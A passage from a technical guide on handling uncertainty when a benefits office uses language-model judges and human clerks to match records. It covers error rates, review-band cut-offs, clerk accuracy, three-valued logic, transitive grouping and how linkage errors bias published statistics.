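If the model's sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity 0.90, a pair with a match probability of 0.5 rises to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10), or 0.89, after a yes from the model and falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.90), or 0.14, after a no. Either answer takes the pair out of Statistics Canada's band. A yes adds 3.1 to the match weight and a no subtracts 2.6, so the model works like an extra field that is less informative than a surname.

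The study tested this on 1,000 pairs of Canadian business records, half of them matches. The non-matches were deliberately hard, each pairing a business with the most similar record known to belong to a different business. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.87, which is what the two rates above would give on a balanced sample. The share of pairs scoring between 0.35 and 0.85 fell from 44.8% to 21.5%. The model took about three hours to process 1,000 pairs on an ordinary processor and roughly 70% less time on a graphics processor.

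The benefits office can't assume that the model would halve its clerks' work too, because its cut-offs are further apart, at 0.10 and 0.98. With the same error rates, a yes would lift a pair above 0.98 only if it started above about 0.85, and a no would take it below 0.10 only if it started below 0.40. Pairs that start between 0.40 and 0.85 would go to a clerk whatever the model answers. The Kowalska pair is one of these, as it would move to 0.95 or 0.29. The office would also have to check how many pairs left the band in the right direction, which the drop from 44.8% to 21.5% doesn't measure.

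The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the first score. But both methods use the same names, and most non-matches reach the review band because their names look alike. Suppose the model wrongly answers yes to 10% of all non-matches but to 30% of these lookalikes. A yes then moves a pair from 0.5 to 0.74 rather than 0.89. In the Canadian results, the model made more mistakes on pairs closest to 0.50, which suggests a problem of this kind. The office should therefore measure both error rates on labelled pairs from its own review band. If it has enough labels, it should measure them separately for the upper and lower parts of the band.

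Only 2% of the office's pairs are matches, whereas half of those in the test were. The model's sensitivity and specificity might carry over to the office's pairs, but the share of its yes answers that are wrong would not. Of the 600 pairs in the office's review band, about 150 are matches. The model would answer yes to about 128 of those and to 45 of the other 450, so 26% of its yes answers would be wrong, compared with about 11% on a balanced sample. This is a good reason to use the answer only to update the probability, not to make the decision.

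### When two models agree

A simpler scheme accepts an answer only if two models agree on it and sends disagreements to a person. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, tested it on 2,000 payment descriptions, the abbreviated shop names on card statements. For each description, both models chose from about 20 candidate merchants or answered that none fitted. The models, with about 30 billion parameters each, agreed on 1,633 descriptions, and 96.9% of those answers matched the experts' labels. The other 367 would go to review.

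Both models wrongly found no match in 46 cases, which a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would never see. Of the 1,304 descriptions that did have a match, one model made this mistake on 88 and the other on 69. If their mistakes were independent, they would have shared about five, so their agreement was far weaker evidence than it looked. Two further models, GPT OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, together corrected only 22 of the 46.

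One stronger model may also be better than two weaker ones. Sonnet alone left only 17 of the 2,000 descriptions undecided and got 96.6% of the rest right, which is statistically indistinguishable from the pair's accuracy. The pair's advantage was that it ran on the company's own machines.

Huang and colleagues also show how a confidence threshold can create false negatives. Their program labelled any choice below the threshold "no match". Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.86 added 64 "no match" labels, 40 of which were wrong. Programs should instead label these tentative choices "not determined".

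The two models can do different jobs. OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and politicians, uses one model as an analyst and a second as a senior reviewer, instructed to look for reasons to distrust the first. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* gives the example of two records for a Chinese politician with the same name, birth month and ethnicity. The second model flagged that one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the national congress and the other in Gansu's, and the pair went to a person. It found this conflict in biographical text that ordinary field comparison would have ignored. OpenSanctions gives no error rates, and it admits that the models sometimes judge it unlikely that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

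### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the first model to reconsider. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, tried this on eight drug reviews, using GPT-5.4 mini to decide from the title and abstract whether each paper belonged in the review. If the model reported less than high confidence, or used words such as "might" or "unclear", the program asked it again and supplied scores from a separate classifier. This happened for 22% of papers, and the model never changed its decision.

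Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that models of this kind can't usefully review their own doubts, but a caching error may explain their finding. Their result of exactly zero is suspicious, and so is their token count. One question used 324 tokens per paper, and asking a second question for 22% of papers should have added about 90 tokens per paper, yet they report 323. Their program stores each answer under a label made from the paper, the test condition, the classifier's result and the model's name. If both questions had the same label, the program would have returned the first answer again without querying the model. The experiment should be rerun before anyone relies on the finding. In the meantime, it's still sensible to put a second question to a different model without showing it the first answer.

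The study's separate classifier flagged a paper as uncertain if either of two tests was positive. One test compared two internal representations of the paper and was never positive. The other checked whether the probabilities of "include" and "exclude" were less than 0.15 apart. This second test, which takes one line of code, therefore flagged the same papers as the full method, 14.5% of the total.

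Those papers included only 21% of the relevant ones. A wider band flagged 42% of papers and caught 53% of the relevant ones, which isn't much better than choosing papers at random. Both bands were centred on 0.5, but relevant papers were rare, so most of them scored well below that. The office's lower cut-off of 0.10 partly avoids this problem, as long as its scores are calibrated.

### How often clerks are wrong

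So far the office's cut-offs have assumed that a clerk always finds the right answer. *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* measured how often trained reviewers disagree, using at least 15,000 pairs of Indiana health records per dataset. Two reviewers judged each pair independently, and a third decided when they differed. The first two disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The highest rate came from a link to a national death register, which had the fewest fields to compare. One reviewer had a disagreement rate of 59% there, possibly from pressing the wrong button.

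If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rate, they disagree about twice as often as each is wrong. The Indiana figures therefore suggest individual error rates of roughly 1% to 7%. The true rates could be higher, because reviewers who make the same mistake don't disagree.

Other measurements are in the same range. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three people reviewed the same 5,740 flagged records from Laos and found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches. All three agreed on 3,191, so at least one other reviewer disagreed with about 6% of the first reviewer's matches. In *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, five reviewers judged whether 30 invented patients qualified for a cancer trial. They were right 96.7% of the time on average and took about 20 seconds per case, but those cases had clear answers,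 which pairs in a review band often don't.

An error rate of 5% therefore seems a reasonable assumption for the office. Of the 600 pairs in the review band, clerks would confirm about 142 of the 150 matches, and also about 22 of the 450 non-matches. Nearly 14% of the pairs they confirm would not be matches, compared with 5.2% of those the first rule accepted automatically. The share is this high despite the clerks' low error rate because most of the pairs they see are non-matches.

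### What a displayed score does to the clerk

Those error rates come from people who judged the records without seeing an AI's answer, but most review screens show one. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. Their agreement with the reference labels rose from 68% to 76% when the prediction was right and fell from 26% to 18% when it was wrong. The AI's mistakes were on articles that people already found hard, so it made their answers worse where they most needed help. They became more confident in both cases. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, also found that AI suggestions made annotators more confident, but no faster.

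People checking an AI's answers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. A clerk at the benefits office would probably notice a wrong digit in a date of birth but could easily miss that a cancelled flight doesn't show where someone lives.

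In the same experiment, people flagged fewer errors if they also had to type in the correct value. If clerks can confirm a match with one click but have to write a reason for rejecting it, the office should expect too many confirmations. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. People who distrusted AI caught more errors but also changed more correct answers.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when the planted rating was four points off, they caught only 55%.

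Reviewers may also defer more to an AI when its judgement is harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers in Greece deliberately wrong marks for identical student work and told them that either an AI or a person had assigned each mark. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that teachers left 22% more unfairness in place when a harsh mark was labelled as the AI's. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The result for harsh marks is worrying for an office whose model proposes stopping payments.

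There is contrary evidence in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), where people moved further away from an AI's view when it accused a speaker of lying, and this effect mostly grew as the AI's stated confidence rose. But in hiring, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. A displayed score changes what people decide, but the office can't predict in which direction it will move its own clerks.

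The simplest precaution is to hide the score until the clerk has recorded an answer. The clerk's screen should instead show the "evidence used" field and any payroll entry. Showing the score afterwards may not be worth the effort. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts first marked events in sleep recordings themselves, then revised their marks after seeing an AI's suggestions. On average, the revised marks were no better than the originals.

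The effect of fatigue is less clear. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have sped up because they got used to the task rather than because they were tired, and a test with ten tables can't show how a clerk performs in the seventh hour of work.

### Recalculating the review band

If a clerk is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, a review costs more than the clerk's time. With a false match at 50 reviews and a missed match at 10, the expected cost of reviewing a pair is

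1 + 0.05 × [50(1 − *p*) + 10*p*]

Accepting the pair costs 50(1 − *p*), which is less than the cost of review when *p* is above 0.97. Rejecting it costs 10*p*, which is less than the cost of review when *p* is below 0.29. The band therefore shrinks from 0.10–0.98 to 0.29–0.97, with nearly all of the change at the lower end. A clerk who reviews a pair at 0.20 will probably find no match, but has a 4% chance of confirming a false one. Each false match costs as much as 50 reviews, so this risk adds an average cost of 2 reviews, the same as rejecting the pair outright.

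The office can recover much of the lost range by having a second clerk check only the pairs that the first clerk calls a match. A non-match then gets through only if both clerks are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the cost of each option is:

| Match probability | Cheapest automatic decision | Perfect clerk | Clerk wrong 5% of the time | Second clerk checks every "match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
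| 0.20 | 2.0 (reject) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 4.0 (reject) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.71 (the Kowalska pair) | 7.1 (reject) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 (accept) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The second check is worth doing for pairs below about 0.62, and it lowers the bottom of the band from 0.29 to 0.14. Above 0.62, most pairs are real matches, and a second clerk would mainly add delay and miss a few more of them. Two clerks looking at the same thin records will share some mistakes, as the two merchant-matching models did, so the real gain is smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent. The gain will be larger if the second clerk has a payroll record that the first didn't.

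### Running the queue

The office should estimate the review workload before it launches the rule. If looking up a payroll record and comparing addresses takes ten minutes, 600 pairs take 100 hours. Lam and colleagues note that clerks resolve a record quickly when it has one obvious candidate and far more slowly when it has several plausible ones, so an average time based on easy cases will be too low. The workload can also be larger than planned. In their smaller sampling design, they planned to review 5% of pairs and ended up with about 7%.

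If pairs enter the review band faster than the clerks can review them, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose the clerks can handle 300 pairs a week, or 1,200 in four weeks, and the office adds a new list every four weeks that puts 1,500 pairs in the band. The backlog then grows by 300 pairs every four weeks. Which pairs the clerks take first depends on how much a review saves, but changing the order won't stop this growth. The office needs to decide in advance at what backlog it will stop adding new lists or hire more clerks.

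The office also needs to measure its own clerks' error rate, and there are two fairly cheap ways to do it.

In blind double review, a second clerk judges a random sample of pairs without seeing the first clerk's answers. If each clerk is wrong 5% of the time, they should disagree on about 6 of every 60 pairs. A much higher rate may mean that one clerk is making more errors, the screen is confusing or the records have too few fields. In the Indiana study, reviewers also trained on 200 pairs with agreed answers, and anyone who disagreed with more than 20% of those answers had more training before starting.

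The office can measure clerks' accuracy by mixing in pairs whose answer it has already established from better evidence. Each clerk needs to judge 59 known non-matches without a mistake before the office can claim, with 95% confidence, that the clerk wrongly confirms at most 5% of non-matches. The office can use known matches to measure how often a clerk wrongly rejects a match. The planted pairs should look like ordinary cases from the review band, because obvious ones will make every clerk seem accurate.

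Neither check covers pairs that never enter the queue, such as those on which two models agree, so the random checks of automatic decisions have to continue.

### When nobody decides in time

Every case in the queue needs a deadline and a default, which is what the rule does if the deadline passes without a decision. The default should be the outcome that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong, and it depends on the question:

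| Unclear question | Default | Cost of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Do these records justify stopping a payment? | Keep paying | Some overpayments until the next check |
| Should the program merge these two records? | Keep them separate | Duplicates |
| Is this letter a complaint? | Treat it as one | Extra letters for a clerk to read |
| Does this paper belong in a systematic review? | Keep it for a full reading | More papers to read |

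Programmers often choose a default by accident. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's program recorded "exclude" with medium confidence whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, so a formatting error could drop a relevant study. Huang and colleagues instead require a retry or a human review after any failed or unreadable answer. HMRC's first rollout stopped payments by default, which is the most harmful kind of default.

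The database should record an expired case as "undecided, default applied", with the date. If it records "no match", the office may later use that entry as a label and recalibrate as if unclear pairs were non-matches. The next run should review the case again, when better evidence may be available.

Even a safe default causes losses when cases go unreviewed. Before OpenSanctions used language models, people decided every candidate pair that lacked perfect structured evidence. Their decisions were good, but they never got to most of the plausible duplicates, so the database kept more split records than the organisation wanted. At the benefits office, if 100 pairs like the Kowalska pair expire every month, the office saves 100 reviews but loses the equivalent of 710.

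## Carrying uncertainty through several rules

Most decisions depend on more than one judgement. Before the benefits office stops a payment, it might have to establish that two records belong to the same person, that this person has moved abroad, and that no exemption applies. Even if each judgement is fairly reliable, a decision that needs all three to be correct may not be.

### How errors combine

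Suppose the office's rule stops a payment if the match and the absence abroad both score above 0.7, and 100 claimants score exactly 0.8 on both. The rule stops all 100 payments. If the scores are calibrated, about 20 of the matches and about 20 of the absences are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, both judgements are right for only about 64 claimants (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), although each judgement passed the 0.7 cut-off.

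If the mistakes are not independent, the number could be from 60 to 80. It is 80 if the 20 wrong matches and the 20 wrong absences concern the same people, and 60 if they concern 40 different people. For probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both hold is at least *p* + *q* − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. The mistakes probably overlap more than they would by chance, because both judgements may rely on the same outdated record, so the true figure is likely to be between 64 and 80.

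The opposite happens when either of two conditions is enough for the office to open an enquiry. If each has a probability of 0.6, the probability that at least one holds is 0.84 when they are independent, but only 0.6 when they always occur together. Assuming independence when mistakes coincide therefore makes an "and" rule too cautious and an "or" rule too ready to act.

Repeated comparisons work like an "or" rule. If the office compares a new claimant with 20 similar records, and each comparison has a false match rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, if the errors are independent. It could be as low as 1% if all the false matches fall on the same claimants, as partly happens with common names. Comparing the same two unchanged records every month hardly raises the chance, because the model will mostly repeat its first answer.

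Longer chains of judgements leave more room for error. A program might read a letter, decide that it is a complaint, find the claimant, identify the disputed payment and choose the right procedure. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With other patterns of error, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of models that carry out tasks in several steps, notes that errors can compound because each step builds on the model's earlier output. An office should therefore check how it measured its 95%. If it tested each step on correct inputs, the 77% is a fair estimate of how often every step goes right, but the tests don't show how later steps behave after a mistake. Some mistakes will do little harm, for example when a misread claim number matches nobody and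 the program stops, while others will lead the program to send a reply to the wrong person.

### Deciding early or late

With several judgements, the office can decide early, by applying a cut-off to each one and passing on only true or false, or decide late, by passing on the probabilities, combining them, and applying one cut-off when it is about to act.

The costs estimated earlier gave a cut-off of 0.83 for stopping a payment when no clerk is available. The table compares three ways of using it, assuming that the two judgements are independent:

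| Match | Moved abroad | Both hold | Early, 0.83 for each | Early, 0.92 for each | Late, 0.83 for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | Stop | Keep paying | Keep paying |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 | Stop | Keep paying | Stop |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

With both cut-offs at 0.83, the office stops the first payment despite a 28% chance that it shouldn't. Raising both to 0.92 prevents this, but then the office misses the second case, in which a near-certain match makes up for a less certain absence. No pair of separate cut-offs gives the same results as the late rule.

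Carrying scores through every rule and deciding only at the end requires better-calibrated scores, because multiplying them compounds their errors. If five independent steps are each scored 0.95 but are right only 90% of the time, all five will be right 59% of the time instead of 77%.

It also needs some account of how the errors are related. The limits above are an easy place to start. Two judgements at 0.99 are both right at least 98% of the time, however their errors are related, so the office can act without knowing more. If the limits fall on both sides of the cut-off, the office can label some cases for the final question, "should this payment stop?", and recalibrate the product like any other score. This corrects for the average dependence in the labelled cases, but the office has to repeat it when one of the judgements changes.

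Finally, the next rule has to accept a probability. Many can't, because they are written procedures, old programs or another organisation's forms with a box for yes or no. Even when the number is passed on, its meaning can be lost. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe how a score can come to refer to something different as it passes between components, and argue that such failures are often "semantic before they are numeric". At the office, a match probability of 0.71 could reach the payments team as a "71% risk score", which a reader would take as the chance that the claimant is ineligible. The hand-over record described earlier prevents some of this by defining the score and the action it applies to.

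There is still a good case for deciding early. A clerk can write to Ms Kowalska that the office accepted the match on 3 March and confirmed the absence on 10 March, and she can dispute either fact much more easily than a combined 0.84. Early deciding also fits better with the American rule that an agency must verify the specific facts behind a penalty. The office can test each rule separately, whereas under late deciding a new version of the absence model also changes how strong a match has to be before a payment stops.

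Early deciding is also fairly safe if the cut-offs are strict. Suppose at most 0.5% of the accepted answers to each of three questions are wrong, and that this also holds among the cases that reach each question. Then at most about 1.5% of the cases that pass all three contain an error, however the errors are related. Strict cut-offs widen the review band for each question, but for suspensions the office should probably accept that, and keep the probabilities in the record so that the last rule can check the combined probability. Late deciding is more useful for mild actions and for choosing which cases a clerk should see first, where an error in the combined probability does little harm.

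### Programs and databases that carry probabilities

Programmers who want to decide late can use a data type designed for it, which Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014) present in *Uncertain〈T〉*. They started from phone location data, which comes with an estimate of its own error. Among the 100 most popular apps on each platform, they found that 22 on Windows Phone and 40 on Android used location, and only one, Pizza Hut's, acted on the error estimate.

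The effects of ignoring uncertainty are easy to measure. Bornholt and colleagues walked around with a phone that calculated their speed every second from two locations. It recorded an average of 3.5 mph, which is plausible, but also 35 seconds above 7 mph and a peak of 59 mph. They also calculated that a driver doing 57 mph in a 60 mph zone would have a 32% chance of a speeding ticket if the police applied the rule `Speed > 60` to speeds calculated from locations accurate to 4 metres.

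Their type stores a whole range of possible values with their probabilities. Adding or dividing two such values gives another uncertain value, and comparing two gives a probability instead of true or false. The program needs a definite answer only when it reaches an if-statement, and there the programmer can state how sure it has to be. Their fitness app praises the user if a speed above 4 mph is more likely than not, but tells the user to speed up only if a speed below 4 mph is at least 90% likely. At the benefits office, the equivalent could look like this:

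```
should_stop = same_person & moved_abroad
if should_stop.Pr(0.98):
    send_notice(record)
```

The program evaluates the if-statement by repeatedly drawing random values for the inputs and counting how often the condition holds. It stops once the answer is statistically clear, so easy cases take few draws. In the walking test, the simple "more likely than not" rule cut the time that the reported speed was above 7 mph from 30 seconds to 4.

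The type tracks when a calculation uses the same value twice, but it treats its inputs as independent unless an expert describes how they are related. For two judgements at 0.8, it would therefore return a 0.64 probability that both are true by default. Programmers can also be surprised that if one branch runs when A is below B and another when A is at least B, neither may run, because the evidence may be too weak for both. An office would need a third branch that sends such cases to a clerk.

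A probabilistic database does something similar for stored records. Each row has a probability, and so does each row in the result of a search. The difficulty is tracking shared evidence. Suppose Ms Kowalska's payment record matches a traveller with probability 0.8, and that traveller made two trips, each with a 0.8 chance of being a permanent move. A program that gives each trip a probability of 0.64 and then treats the two as independent reasons gets 1 − 0.36², or 0.87, which is above the 0.83 cut-off. But both reasons depend on the same match, so the combined probability can't exceed 0.8. The correct figure, if the trips are independent, is 0.8 × 0.96, or 0.77.

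*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) presents an extension to the widely used PostgreSQL database that avoids this mistake by recording which original rows each result depends on. The recording alone makes a query take around two to three times as long. Calculating the probabilities takes additional time, and no efficient method is known for the worst case, although many ordinary queries are manageable.

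Most of the earlier systems are now hard or impossible to run. Trio works only with PostgreSQL 8.2 or 8.3, MystiQ needs a version of Java that went out of service in 2009, and Orchestra no longer compiles because some of the servers it depended on are gone. Bornholt and colleagues' type is still available in add-on libraries, such as a Rust library that includes *hypothesis.rs* (on docs.rs), and a blog post also called *Uncertain⟨T⟩* discusses a Swift version.

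Ordinary software seldom uses these designs, and the computing they require is probably a minor reason. The main obstacle is probably that they need calibrated probabilities and a description of the dependence between them, and most offices have neither. The benefit also doesn't carry over to other systems, because the if-statement produces an ordinary true or false, and the program passes only that on. The language-model filters now built into databases have the same limitation, since they return a plain list of rows.

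### Rules with three values

An office that decides early can still avoid forcing every judgement into true or false. Databases have long had a third value. Crunchy Data's *Logical Operators*, a page of PostgreSQL documentation, gives the rules for combining it, with "null" standing for "unknown". With the office's "not determined" in its place, they are:

| A | B | A and B | A or B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
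| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | not determined | not determined | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true |
| false | not determined | false | not determined | true |
| not determined | not determined | not determined | not determined | not determined |

Applying the fifth row can save a lot of work. If payroll data show that a claimant is still in the UK, "same person and moved abroad" is false whether or not the match is correct, so no clerk has to review the match. The office should therefore start with the condition that takes the least work to check. For this purpose, it can also treat a judgement in the review band as "not determined" until a clerk has decided it.

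The table only helps if every program follows it. Suppose the office selects the people to pay with this condition:

```
WHERE NOT (same_person AND moved_abroad)
```

If `same_person` is true and `moved_abroad` is unknown, then `same_person AND moved_abroad` is unknown, and so is its negation. A database returns only the rows for which the condition is true, so a payment list selected with `WHERE NOT (same_person AND moved_abroad)` leaves the claimant out, even though nobody decided to stop the payment. Writing `WHERE (same_person AND moved_abroad) IS NOT TRUE` instead keeps the claimant on the list until both conditions are known to be true.

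Python loses the third value in a different way. If `None` stands for "not determined", `None or False` should give `None` according to the table, but Python gives `False`. `False or None` does give `None`, so the result depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the conditions. Python also gets "not" wrong, as in the earlier example of the second claim. The office should write its own functions for "and", "or" and "not", and test them against all nine combinations of the three values.

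### When pairs become groups

When matching records, most systems conclude that A matches C if A matches B and B matches C. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rule, called transitivity, and its counterpart: if A matches B but B doesn't match C, then A doesn't match C. Both rules save money because the system can infer answers instead of asking a model for them, but they also spread any wrong answer to pairs that no model has compared.

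Suppose the office has a third record. A is Maria Kowalska, B is "M. Kowalski" with no date of birth, and C is Maria's brother Marek Kowalski, who once lived at the same address. The model gives a match probability of 0.90 to both A and B and B and C, but only 0.05 to A and C, because their first names and dates of birth differ. A program that accepts the two 0.90 matches puts all three records under one person, and Marek's move abroad could then stop Maria's payment.

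The three scores can't all be taken at face value, since A and C must match if both strong links are right. Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg, in *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage*, note that people who link three or more files usually compare them two at a time and then reconcile the contradictions ad hoc. They propose listing every possible grouping, multiplying the pair probabilities that each one implies, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For the three Kowalski records this gives:

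| Grouping | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are one person | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 | 18% |
| A and B match, C is someone else | 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.95 | 39% |
| B and C match, A is someone else | 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 39% |
| A and C match, B is someone else | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Three different people | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.95 | 4% |

The link between A and B, which looked 90% certain, is now only 57% likely, and a clerk should look at all three records. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the three comparisons are independent, which Sadinle and colleagues admit is false. They also offer a model that estimates whole groups at once and can leave a group undecided. Neither method is practical for large groups, because three records can be grouped in five ways, five records in 52 ways, and ten records in 115,975 ways.

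Simple merging can do great damage on large files, because a single false link between two groups of 50 records creates 2,500 false pairs. *TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) matched invented company records from five sources, using two models. Of the pairs that the weaker model accepted directly, 86% were right. Once the implied pairs were counted, precision fell to 0.02%, because false links had joined unrelated companies into huge groups. The stronger model's precision fell from 98% to 87%, but its recall rose from 78% to 87%, because merging also recovered true matches that the model had missed. Merging through a third record is therefore useful only when the direct links are very reliable.

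The office can get a warning of possible errors without any labels by also asking the model about the implied pairs. De Meer Pardo and Braschler's stronger model accepted 213,000 pairs, which implied another 69,000. When asked about those, it rejected 48,500. The researchers then looked for the few links holding each contradictory group together and checked those first. With 10,000 labelled pairs, this removed 78% of the false pairs and only 2% of the true ones. With the weaker model, it removed 96% of the false pairs but also 36% of the true ones.

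#### Inconsistent triangles in language-model matching

Okayama, Ito and Morishima (2026), in *Learning from unknown-unknowns*, used such contradictions to find mistakes that a language model makes with high confidence, which never reach a review band. They call three records an inconsistent triangle if the model matches two of the pairs and rejects the third. For three records with match probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, they calculate

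score = *pq*(1 − *r*) + *qr*(1 − *p*) + *rp*(1 − *q*)

The score is 0 if the model is certain that all three pairs match, and 1 if it is certain of two matches and one non-match. The three Kowalski records score 0.78. Okayama and colleagues labelled the pairs in the 100 highest-scoring triangles and used the labels to retrain GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They compared this with labelling random pairs and with labelling the pairs that the model scored closest to 0.5. These are the F1 scores on separate test records:

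| Records | No retraining | Random pairs | Pairs nearest 0.5 | Inconsistent triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Library books | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Music | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| Products from many shops | 0.610 | 0.542 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Products from Amazon and Walmart | 0.818 | 0.717 | 0.946 | 0.886 |

The triangles did best or tied for best in four of the five rows, but mostly by small margins, and the comparisons come mainly from a single run. The labelling budget is unclear because Okayama and colleagues report about 450 different pairs for most datasets, although 100 triangles contain at most 300. They may have added pairs to balance matches and non-matches.

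The method was weaker on the Amazon and Walmart products because few of those records had any match. Their training data contained only 20 inconsistent triangles, compared with 2,089 for the other set of products. The benefits office would also find few triangles when comparing two files that list each person once, but it should find more when searching one file for duplicates or linking several agencies' records.

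In the datasets where the model was already accurate, most inconsistent triangles arose because the model wrongly rejected one pair among three records that belonged together, so merging them would have been correct. In De Meer Pardo and Braschler's data, however, rejected implied pairs were mostly a sign of false links. The office can therefore tell from an inconsistent triangle that at least one of the three judgements is wrong, but not which one. It shouldn't merge across a rejected pair automatically. It should also store the individual links as well as the group number, so that a clerk who finds a bad link can split the group.

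#### One score for a whole group

Grouping can also hide uncertainty that the model did express. Until September 2026, the machine-learning matching in AWS Entity Resolution, Amazon's commercial record-matching service, gave every record in a group the same confidence score. Suppose a group contains two almost certain matches and one borderline record, all with a score of 0.90. Any cut-off accepts or rejects all three together, so 0.85 lets in the borderline record and 0.95 rejects the two good matches.

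AWS (2026) now gives each record its own score, and suggests a high threshold for automatic merges and a lower one for uses where more errors are acceptable. The announcement presents this mainly as a way for marketers to reach more people, and includes no calibration figures. An office would have to check the new scores on its own records, as it would any other scores.

Even a score for each record doesn't show whether two particular records in a group refer to the same person. "M. Kowalski" may clearly belong with one of the other two records, and so receive a high score, even though Maria and Marek are probably different people. Before a record about one of them affects a payment to the other, the rule should check the match probability of those two records, which here is 0.05.

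## How wrong and missed matches distort later results

An organisation that has linked its records usually uses them to produce statistics. The benefits office might publish how many claimants died last year, or study whether people with longer work histories earn more after they leave benefits. Wrong and missed links carry over into these results, and someone who sees only the published figure cannot notice them.

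### How a linkage error reaches a result

The office keeps work histories in its own file, and the later earnings are in the payroll file. A false match puts a stranger's earnings next to a claimant's work history, which usually makes any relationship between the two look weaker. A missed match drops the claimant from the study. That does little harm if the losses are random, but people who often move house are harder to link, and their earnings may differ from other people's.

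When a person can have several records, linkage errors also change the number of people counted. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and 200 of them return once. If the linkage misses 10% of the return visits, 20 patients are counted as 40. The hospital then counts 1,020 patients, of whom 180 returned, so the readmission rate appears to be 17.6% instead of 20%. False matches do the reverse, merging two patients into one who seems to be ill more often.

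The most direct route is to read the link itself as a fact. Doidge and colleagues give the example of a death register, where analysts take a link to mean that the person has died and no link to mean that the person is alive. Suppose the office checks 100,000 people, 2% of whom have died, and the linkage finds 90% of the deaths and wrongly links 0.5% of the living:

| | Dead | Alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
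| Linked to a death | 1,800 | 490 | 2,290 |
| Not linked | 200 | 97,510 | 97,710 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The office would report that 2.3% had died, and the error in that figure is tolerable for many purposes. But 490 of the 2,290 people it flagged as dead, about a fifth, are alive.

The count can be right even when many of the links are wrong. If the linkage wrongly linked only 0.2% of the living, it would flag 1,996 people, almost exactly the true number, but 196 of them would be alive. Someone estimating a rate may therefore choose the cut-off at which false and missed links cancel out, as Doidge and colleagues note. That cut-off would be a poor choice for deciding whose pension to stop.

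If the office knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one:

true share = (flagged share − false match rate) / (recall − false match rate)

In the first example, this is (0.0229 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005), or 2.0%.

### Why wrong links flatten a relationship

Suppose each extra year of past work goes with £400 more in annual earnings after leaving benefits. In a false match, the earnings belong to someone else. If that person is effectively chosen at random, the claimant's work history is unrelated to those earnings, so the slope among false matches is zero. With 20% false matches, the office would measure about £320 instead of £400. With the 5.2% from its first rule, it would measure about £379.

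Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, a review of the field, cite a 1965 paper by Neter and colleagues for the warning that false links distort estimated relationships. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give a more general formula, where *s* is the false match share:

measured slope = (1 − *s*) × slope among true matches + *s* × slope among false matches

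The formula assumes that the explanatory variable, here years of work, has the same average and spread among true and false matches.

The slope among false matches is rarely zero, because the fields used for matching are related to people's other characteristics. For example, two strangers of the same age in the same postcode area probably have fairly similar jobs. If the slope among false matches is £150, the office will measure £350, so the slope shrinks by 12% although 20% of the links are wrong.

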